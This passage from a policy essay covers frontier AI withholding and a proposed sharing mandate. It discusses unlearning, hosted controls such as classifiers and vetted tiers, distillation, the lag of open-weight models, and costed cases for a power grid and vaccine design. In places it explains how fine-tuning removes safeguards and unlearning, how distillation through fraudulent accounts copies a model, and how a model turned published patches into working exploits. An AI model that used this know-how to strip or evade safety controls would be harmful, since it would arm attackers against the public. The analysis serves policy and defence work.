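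Results from the Chinese developer Z.ai suggest the same thing. Z.ai advertised "emergent cyber capabilities" in its open-weight model GLM-5.3, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain over the previous version came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

The Moonshot comparison has two weaknesses. First, a test that a model nearly aces can hide differences in skill. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model couldn't do, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and a harder test might have shown a wider gap. Second, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Moonshot didn't filter from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Nobody has published a test of from-scratch filtering for hacking at this scale, and that approach might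 work better.

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept significant hacking ability after Moonshot's cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the two models on breaking into three simulated networks. They performed about equally, and neither finished the hardest network. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to organisations it had checked, whereas anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

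### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering training data can't remove hazardous knowledge from an already trained model, and retraining a frontier model costs too much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove such knowledge from trained models, which they call unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, which trains a model further on harmful and harmless examples. The training pushes the model's internal activity on harmful examples away from its original pattern, so that the model can no longer process the subject coherently, while keeping its activity on harmless examples as it was. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering when the researchers simply asked the model questions.

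The unlearning method did much worse once researchers changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning soon restored the biology knowledge, even when the new text was harmless and unrelated to biology. An earlier study by Jain and colleagues may explain why. It found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, which more fine-tuning can remove. Other unlearning methods have had similar trouble, and some also damage unrelated abilities.

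Circuit breaking helped where filtering was weak. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the answer, and did best across the tests overall. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, on the theory that wrong facts would be harder to correct than gaps in its knowledge. This failed and sometimes raised the model's exam score. They suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

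A more promising approach is to train a new model on the outputs of another, using only acceptable data, so that the new weights never acquire the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have shown that this resists fine-tuning only for models of up to 500 million weights and over 500 fine-tuning steps. For now, anyone who wants to share the weights of a model that continues to lack this knowledge has to decide to do so before training begins.

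### Controls on a hosted model

Refusals hide a model's hazardous abilities without removing them. That can be enough for a hosted model, because users never get the weights. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model.

Classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. They also block some harmless exchanges and miss some dangerous ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its improved classifiers for chemical and biological weapons refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and that no attack had obtained full answers to all eight test questions in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

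Wrongly refusing 0.05 percent of harmless requests is a very low error rate, but dangerous requests are rare too. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 99 of them. It would also refuse about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98 percent of the requests it refused would be harmless. This is a small nuisance for chatbot users, but it could make the service useless for a virology laboratory, whose ordinary questions are all close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

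Cybersecurity is harder still. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable after the Amazon report also stops more harmless coding requests.

**Usage limits and logs** address patterns that no single request reveals. Limits slow down anyone who needs many answers, and logs let the provider investigate afterwards. Logs help little if the harm follows within hours, and they are a drawback for a hospital or law firm that can't let outsiders store its data.

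**Identity checks and vetted tiers** base access on who is asking rather than what they ask for. This suits cybersecurity, where a defender and a thief may make the same request. Anthropic takes this approach in its three tiers for security work and its separate scheme for life scientists. But an identity check reveals little about a person's intentions. An approved company can have a dishonest employee, and criminals can steal an approved account.

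O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining user vetting with filtered training, which might suit biology well. A provider could train the model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database, accessible to the model only when it is serving a trusted user. Someone who got past the classifiers on an ordinary account could then extract much less dangerous information.

Hosted access can also give customers too much control over a model, since many providers let them fine-tune it without seeing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid the safeguards of an open model and a closed one, the closed one through its provider's own service. A provider that offers fine-tuning has to check the customer's training data as well as the requests.

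### Copying a model through its answers

Users can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to get a small one that is cheap to run. A rival can do it through ordinary hosted access, without the teacher's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, an account total also reported by the news site Forkast. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have stopped very little. Providers have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, but a university that sends a model 100,000 questions for honest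 research can look much the same.

That summer Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. He is an American official speaking during a trade conflict, and Moonshot would have had little time to do it, since the public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and then from July 1. But The Decoder noted that K3's test results fit the accusation. K3 was far behind American models at hacking, as one would expect if it had learned from Fable, whose filters passed hacking questions to an older model.

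If that is what happened, filters on a teacher also limit what its students can learn. But the limit didn't last long. Within about three months, Moonshot raised its score on its own hacking test from 33 to 81 percent, which it attributes to more post-training.

Distillation makes any duty to offer hosted access to a model riskier for the developer, because each new customer could be collecting its outputs to train a rival model. Keeping a model private can slow rivals by denying them this data, which gives the developer a commercial reason to call the model dangerous.

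### How long withholding can work

Withholding a model does not protect anyone from people who can get the same ability elsewhere. It can only restrict abilities that the best open-weight models lack, since no provider can stop someone from using a model they have downloaded.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was 337, and on December 3 it had been 93 days since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

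Open-weight models have lagged closed models by longer in hacking than in overall ability. In October 2026, before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists that result among the research group's findings, puts the average gap in overall ability since January at four months.

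| Estimate | What it compares | Best open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, matching Mythos 5 | About 5 months, going by release dates |

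These estimates count from a closed model's release. Developers may have had the same ability in private for some time before that, so their own lead is probably longer than their customers'.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone else gets similar tools. The provider determines who gets that time. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, so a partner had almost five months. A company that had to wait for Anthropic's application scheme to open on October 6 had four weeks.

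After finding a flaw, defenders still have to repair it and distribute the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A defender who publishes a fix but is slow to distribute it may therefore be showing attackers where to look.

Once an open model has caught up, continued withholding mostly affects people who follow the rules. Withholding still has some benefit, because a model the size of K3.1 Pro needs expensive hardware, and AISI's comparison covers only three networks. But that benefit shrinks every month, while the harm to a hospital that can't get the better tool stays the same.

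One developer's restraint achieves equally little unless other developers do the same. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, higher than K3.1 Pro after the cuts. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing open models past what closed ones could already do.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Withholding has better prospects in biology than in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that are rare in the training data, and much of the dangerous knowledge in biology seems to be of this kind. Filtering doesn't seem to work on general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. Hacking skill looks more like a general ability than a set of facts, which would explain why Moonshot's cuts achieved so little.

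Misusing a virus also involves physical steps that require materials, equipment and practice, which a model can describe but not supply. Attacking software requires a computer, and a model working as an agent can carry out much of the attack.

Ignorance makes a model less useful in biology too, though the loss is smaller. The exam that O'Brien and colleagues used covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that deliver some gene therapies and Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. A model that knows nothing about them would be little help to a vaccine maker, though most other users wouldn't notice.

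The case for sharing AI capabilities is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because an attack and a repair start from the same discovery. A software flaw that a defender finds first and fixes in time no longer threatens anyone. But knowing how a virus could become more dangerous doesn't protect anyone until somebody has developed, tested and manufactured a vaccine. A government could therefore sensibly widen access to hacking tools faster than access to the most dangerous biological capabilities.

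Open-weight developers have not separated useful from hazardous capability so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety group SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, although it was only a few months behind the leading American models on both. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Filtering for biology has so little downside that open developers could adopt it without losing many customers. It would do the most good in open models, since no provider monitors their use.

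### The case for open weights

Once users download a model's weights, the provider can't change or withdraw their copy or see what they do with it. No hosted service can promise this. When Anthropic had to switch off its models in June 2026, a hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. AISI, which is very concerned about misuse, says that some of its safety research depends on having the weights.

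They can also be much cheaper. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Defenders and criminals with little money might both reasonably choose the cheapest model.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the case for open models in poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most of the rest can't train a strong model of their own, but they can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their language and laws. If richer countries restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers with less oversight. American prosecutors did break up a network that had smuggled at least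 $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. But that case involved chips rather than model weights, and people have no need to smuggle a model they can freely download.

The other argument is that warnings about open models have so far exceeded the harm. A few weeks before the end of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached about that level and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws followed, including one in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and thinks "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead. Lambert still thinks open models give defenders some balance against attackers.

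One quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers need time to turn a new tool into a business and companies often discover break-ins long after they happen. But it does count against the most alarming predictions made in April. By autumn, a model with the skills that had frightened banks and governments was available to everyone, and the result so far has been an exhausting amount of repair work.

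## A sharing mandate for advanced AI, built part by part

Open models now catch up with closed ones within months, so a sharing mandate would mostly affect who gets a new ability first. That can matter a lot, as it did for the organisations that had Claude Mythos five months before an open model matched it. Researchers and governments have proposed many ways to share advanced AI, but most depend on the sharer's goodwill.

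### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three options. A government or company can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and trained people. It can share access to finished systems, through an app, a programming interface or open weights. Or it can share the money made from AI, for example through cash transfers or a global fund.

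A single resource is of little use on its own, since a country with chips but no engineers can't train a model. Money is the most flexible thing to share, but shareholders would resist giving it away. Access to a model spares the recipient the cost of development, though even a modest price can be too high. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

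Dennis and colleagues also list five difficulties. The market may spread AI's benefits anyway. Companies and governments may never agree on a scheme. Sharing may put dangerous abilities in more hands or speed up a race between developers. Leading states may hold back whatever they consider strategic, and a powerful country may use the promise of access to coerce a weaker one. The first point is fair for chatbots, which people in most countries can already use, but it doesn't apply to a model like Mythos, which its developer withheld.

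Other plans tie sharing to control. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is a similar plan modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Its members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits broadly, and together keeping essential inputs such as chips from countries that stay out, as described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

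Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, copies the nuclear institutions most closely. The paper proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would promote research and access and also check safeguards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that complied with those safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models together in a single public-private project, which Belfield thinks would be more legitimate and secure than leaving the work to large companies or one state.

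Chips are promising to control because few companies make them. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers produce each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. But the plan assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. Gomes's example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, is an early warning of this. Despite severe export restrictions on chips, the company claimed that R1 rivalled the leading closed models at a fraction of their cost.

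### American packages and a Chinese organisation

Governments have meanwhile started their own programmes. The US Commerce Department's programme to promote exports of American AI had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as the department expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 packages, each put together by several companies, and invited companies to apply from November 30 for help with particular sales abroad (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026)). Any federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

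The AI Exports Program is a sales programme that gives nobody abroad a right to buy. It will widen access where there is a paying customer, but a rural hospital that no company wants as a customer will get nothing from it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members. Brazil and Ethiopia also joined, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).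 On July 17, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is a useful but small way to share know-how. The public accounts of the agreement mention no duty on Chinese companies to give anyone access to a model. WAICO also sits outside the United Nations system, although the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, had called for a framework centred on the UN. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing and told the conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

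### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and collected the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, whereas AI is useful across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do much of the AI research, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

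For a sharing mandate, the difficulty of detection matters most. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant should hold with what it does hold, and a shortfall warns them that some may have been diverted. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. A mandate that handed over weights would therefore lack the nuclear bargain's main safeguard. Hosted access restores part of that safeguard, because every request passes through computers that someone can audit.

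Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without being a close match. It gives people concepts, lets them discuss ambitious plans and shows what is likely to fail. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan that the United States took to the United Nations, is a warning against schemes that look like one country's attempt to stay ahead. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues see no such common ground on AI yet.

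Hatz also reports the complaint that a "club" of advanced countries would widen the gap between its members and everyone else. Many countries without frontier AI developers have made the same complaint about nuclear suppliers for decades, and they would have little reason to accept inspection under an AI scheme if the AI suppliers alone had written its rules.

### Benefiting from a technology and controlling it

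In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar device in 1723, forceps became standard in Europe within about ten years. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrast the family's secrecy with Volvo's decision to let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free.

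They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One of their five arguments rests on human rights. They say it is strongest when a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet a basic need, and they don't think most uses of AI have reached that point. This suggests a fairly narrow mandate for now, covering hospitals, water and electricity before ordinary businesses.

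Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to the technology's benefits from a right to help govern it, which they think people probably also have. Many governments care more about control than about benefits. Dennis and colleagues call this control technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside influence.

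Access to somebody else's model doesn't give a country self-determination and can leave it worse off. If a country plans around a promised service and the provider breaks the promise, it is more vulnerable than if it had never relied on the service. A provider may also attach conditions, such as using only its cloud or not building a competing model. Gomes adds that falling prices don't solve this, because a country that once lacked hardware then depends on a foreign platform instead. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. No plausible mandate would make the other countries independent, but one could make the terms of their dependence less arbitrary.

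### The pandemic set-aside

The closest existing model for a duty to share output is in the WHO Pandemic Agreement. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries could not get vaccines. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, explains that in the negotiations these countries were reluctant to hand over pathogens and data if they could be left without vaccines again.

Article 12 of the agreement, in the text kept by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets out an exchange. Countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer gives the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it is producing for that pathogen. It must donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making ten million doses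 a week would aim to provide two million, at least one million of them free. Manufacturers commit to this by signing binding contracts. Distribution depends on risk and need.

The agreement doesn't define "affordable". Indonesia has proposed the verified cost of production plus a capped margin, but left the percentage blank, according to a table of proposals by the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries. Sharing know-how is voluntary too, because transfer under Article 11 is "as mutually agreed".

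The set-aside is not yet binding. Its details belong in an annex that was first due at the 2026 World Health Assembly. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, 2025). Negotiators now aim to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September 2026 they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

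Vaccine makers have a reason to sign because they need pathogen data. An AI version of the exchange would lack that incentive, so governments would have to offer AI developers something comparable, perhaps land and electricity for data centres, public datasets or the right to sell to public bodies.

### The draft

The mandate below borrows a rule for each of its seven parts. The time limits are illustrative, and somebody would have to negotiate them.

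| Part | Rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer that supplies a model to outside customers refuses an eligible applicant, or offers no reasonable terms within 30 days | Compulsory licences under TRIPS |
| Beneficiary | Operators of essential services and public-interest researchers that accept checks; no AI developers | Compulsory licences; the nuclear bargain |
| Thing transferred | Hosted access, with training in how to use it | Reactor fuel and closed centrifuges |
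| Price | Running cost plus a capped margin, without research costs; part of the reserve is free | Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty; the Pandemic Agreement |
| Conditions | Named users, approved purposes, no resale, no training of rival models | American 123 agreements; Gilead's licence |
| Enforcement | An independent body inspects both sides and rules within 14 days; appeals take ten more | IAEA inspection |
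| Withdrawal | Immediate suspension for suspected misuse, with a review in three days; otherwise 90 days' notice | Gilead's protection for patients |

**The trigger** has to define reasonable terms, since the march-in petitions failed partly because nobody had done so. An offer would be reasonable if it met the price rule and gave the applicant the same quality of service as other customers. A time limit is equally important. Indian law ordinarily allows six months for negotiating a drug licence, and an AI model may have lost its lead by then.

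A developer could still refuse on safety grounds, but it would need a reason that applied to the applicant. It could not, for example, refuse the Bundesbank because a model was too dangerous for general release if JPMorganChase already had it. Since the duty covers only models that outsiders already use, no developer would have to release one that it considered unready. But a developer could exploit this limit by keeping its best model to itself and selling only products built on it. The mandate could cover those products, but extending it to a purely internal model would force the kind of release that the rule is meant to avoid.

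**Beneficiaries** would apply directly, not through their governments. Rwanda's government had to notify the WTO before Apotex could export any drugs there, and a hospital shouldn't miss out because a ministry is slow or hostile. But a developer in California can't easily tell whether a foreign water company is genuine, so a national regulator or security agency would often have to vouch for it. Some people would probably still get nothing. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Iran, Russia, Syria and several other countries from their services, and governments that impose sanctions would be unlikely to make an exception for a new mandate.

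**Hosted access** requires an internet connection, which two billion people lack, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. It also means sending sensitive data abroad. Gomes discusses chips that can prove which software they are running, and protected areas of a processor that keep weights and data confidential. With these, a developer might place a locked copy of a model in the recipient's own country, much as suppliers have installed centrifuges that nobody may open. That would ease the worry about data, but an attacker with physical possession of the machine would have plenty of time to try to defeat the lock. Nobody should rely on this for the most dangerous models until it has survived serious attempts to break it.

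**Inspection** would cover both developers and recipients, unlike in the nuclear bargain. An AI body could check a sample of recipients' logs for misuse and record how much capacity each developer had provided, how long applicants had waited and how many the developer had refused. The body would need engineers who could judge a safety claim, and members from both recipient and supplier countries.

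During an appeal, the applicant would keep its access unless the developer produced specific evidence of danger, much as Natco could keep selling its generic while Bayer appealed. The body would be weakest at punishing breaches. The IAEA, for example, can only report a breach to the Security Council, where the response depends on politics. Contracts signed in advance, on the WHO model, would let the body claim damages or draw on a deposit. Governments would still have to make developers sign, most easily by making it a condition of public money, land or electricity.

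### What a reserved share would cost

A security scan in which Mythos 5.2 reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $120 at Anthropic's list price. The other numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the size of the duty. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 of these scans a day, spends $40 on chips, electricity and staff for each, and must reserve 2 percent of its capacity under the mandate. That reserve is 2,000 scans a day, enough for 14,000 organisations to scan their systems once a week.

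Half of the reserve goes to the poorest countries for free, a split modeled on the Pandemic Agreement. The other users pay the running cost plus 10 percent, or $44 a scan.

| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by users (1,000 scans at $44) | $44,000 | $16.1 million |
| Developer's running cost (2,000 scans at $40) | $80,000 | $29.2 million |
| Shortfall | $36,000 | $13.1 million |
| Same 2,000 scans at the list price | $240,000 | $87.6 million |

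A paying user would spend $2,288 a year instead of $6,240. The developer would lose the $13.1 million shortfall if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If it could have sold the capacity at the list price, it would lose $71.5 million, about 1.6 percent of what it would earn from selling all its capacity.

Applying Article V's price rule to all users would remove the shortfall. If a public fund paid the $44 for the poorest users, the developer would receive $32.1 million a year, enough to cover its running costs but not its research.

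Unlike vaccines and uranium, computing capacity can't be stored. The reserve should therefore give beneficiaries the right to go to the front of the queue, and the developer should be free to sell whatever they don't use that day. A reserve set as a percentage also grows with the developer, whereas Apotex could sell Rwanda only the fixed quantity on its licence.

A reserve this size can serve users whom the market neglects, but it can't cover most defenders, who would still have to buy access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Scanning for 200,000 of them every week would take about 29 percent of this developer's capacity.

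### A power grid

A national power company in a country of 12 million people might run old control software, some of it written in-house. The fixes that large partners make to Linux or Windows would then solve only part of its problem. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that, for most of its new participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on this company would.

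Under the draft, the company applies and hears nothing for 30 days. The independent body rules in its favor within 14 days, and the developer loses an appeal ten days later. Even if access starts only after the appeal, the company waits at most 54 days. Anthropic's partners got Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published a comparable open model 148 days later. If the company had applied on June 9, it would have had about three months to find and fix its own flaws before anyone could download a similar tool. India's six-month negotiation period would have left it no time.

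The conditions fit this case fairly well. The developer can restrict the model to copies of the company's own software, so a thief who steals a password can't simply use it to attack another country's grid. If something looks wrong, the developer can suspend one account without cutting off the rest of the country. Other countries benefit too, since attacks can spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data, even with China, to prevent collisions in space.

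Repair would be harder. Operators can't restart a grid's control systems whenever they like, and the company may have only two people who understand them. A list of 300 flaws that nobody has time to fix is mostly a danger, because it might leak. The access would need to come with people who can help with repairs, just as cheap lenacapavir needs nurses and clinics.

The company may also refuse the offer, because using a hosted model would mean putting details of its weak points on computers in a foreign country whose intelligence services might want them. A government that regards the model's home state as a possible enemy would have good reason to choose a slightly weaker model that runs on its own machines.

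### Vaccine design

A biological design model proposes new molecules, such as a protein that teaches the immune system to recognise a virus. A vaccine maker in a poorer country could use one to start work on a local disease that large companies ignore. The same capability might help someone make a virus more dangerous, so these models are a much harder test for a sharing mandate.

Withdrawing access is the first safeguard to fail. Suspending an account stops further requests, but the user already has the harmful design, which is a small file. Reading the logs a week later would also be too late, so inspectors have to check each result before it leaves the developer's computers.

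The draft would therefore need to transfer less. The vaccine maker could submit a target and receive a short list of candidates that specialists had reviewed, but it could not query the model freely. Some security products similarly give customers Mythos's results without direct access. A week-long review would be too slow for a company under cyberattack, but it would add little to the months of laboratory work and trials that a vaccine needs.

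Confidentiality is a problem here too. The reviewers would see what the vaccine maker was working on, and the developer might have a drug business or a partner that competes with the vaccine maker. An independent body could employ the reviewers, at some cost, and bar them from working for either side.

Even then, a good design may not help the vaccine maker much, because it would still have to work out how to manufacture the product, as Afrigen did. In a fast-moving pandemic, it would often be safer and quicker to share finished doses, as the Pandemic Agreement intends. Access to the design model makes most sense for a company that already has a factory and experienced staff and is working on a disease that nobody else is trying to prevent.

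### Objections

**The home state's veto.** No contract between a developer and an independent body would have prevented the American order of June 2026. Any treaty would include a security exception like Article 73 of TRIPS, because states with frontier developers wouldn't sign without one. A treaty could still require a government to name the organisations it wanted to cut off, give the body its reasons in confidence, and allow a winding-down period unless an attack was imminent. A government that followed those terms could not have cut off every foreign user at 90 minutes' notice.

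The US government has recently moved towards more control. In November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion (BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Chips going to American-owned companies that meet reporting rules are exempt. A Brazilian university may therefore need American permission to get chips for its own data centre, while an American cloud company that meets those rules can build one in Brazil without it. The same rule restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

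The United States might still accept limits on its veto because it wants other countries to buy American AI, and a promise not to switch it off would make it easier to sell. That argument would probably persuade trade officials more than security officials.

**Dependence.** Beneficiaries could reduce the danger by keeping their data and procedures usable with more than one model, and by having access to developers in at least two countries. The 90 days' notice would give them time to switch. A neutral country could also hold a spare copy of the weights, as Kazakhstan holds uranium for the IAEA, but that copy could also be stolen, and the custodian would need a large cluster of chips to run it. For most countries a downloaded open model is a better fallback, even if it is somewhat weaker.

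**Weaker incentives.** The historical studies of forced licensing can't show how much a mandate known in advance would discourage investment. In the worked example, the duty costs the developer at most 1.6 percent of its potential revenue, which is unlikely to stop anyone from training a model. The greater risk is that many governments impose such duties. If ten each demanded 2 percent of capacity, the developer would have to reserve a fifth of it, so an agreement would need to cap the total. It should also fix the price formula before developers invest, because uncertainty about what officials may demand later can deter companies as much as the price itself.

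**Faster racing.** Dennis and colleagues write that a lagging country has less reason to gamble on building its own frontier model if it trusts a promise of benefits. But they also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which sharing the technology itself can narrow the gap and tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Hosted access narrows the gap less than sharing weights would, provided users don't train rival models on the answers. A strong coding model could still speed up a competitor's research, so the draft excludes AI developers, but it would be hard to keep out a university laboratory that works closely with one.

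**Open-weight substitutes.** Even if anyone can soon download a similar model, a mandate would still offer a supervised alternative to the unapproved tools that Gomes warns about. In a 2025 survey that Gomes cites, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Subsidised access would keep more staff on a monitored service, where somebody could notice misuse, though it wouldn't attract people who want to avoid being watched.

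Once an open model does a particular job as well as the closed one, the duty to share the closed one should lapse for that job. Users would still need hardware. A power company that can't afford the machines to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would then benefit more from cheap computing time than from a right to use a closed model.
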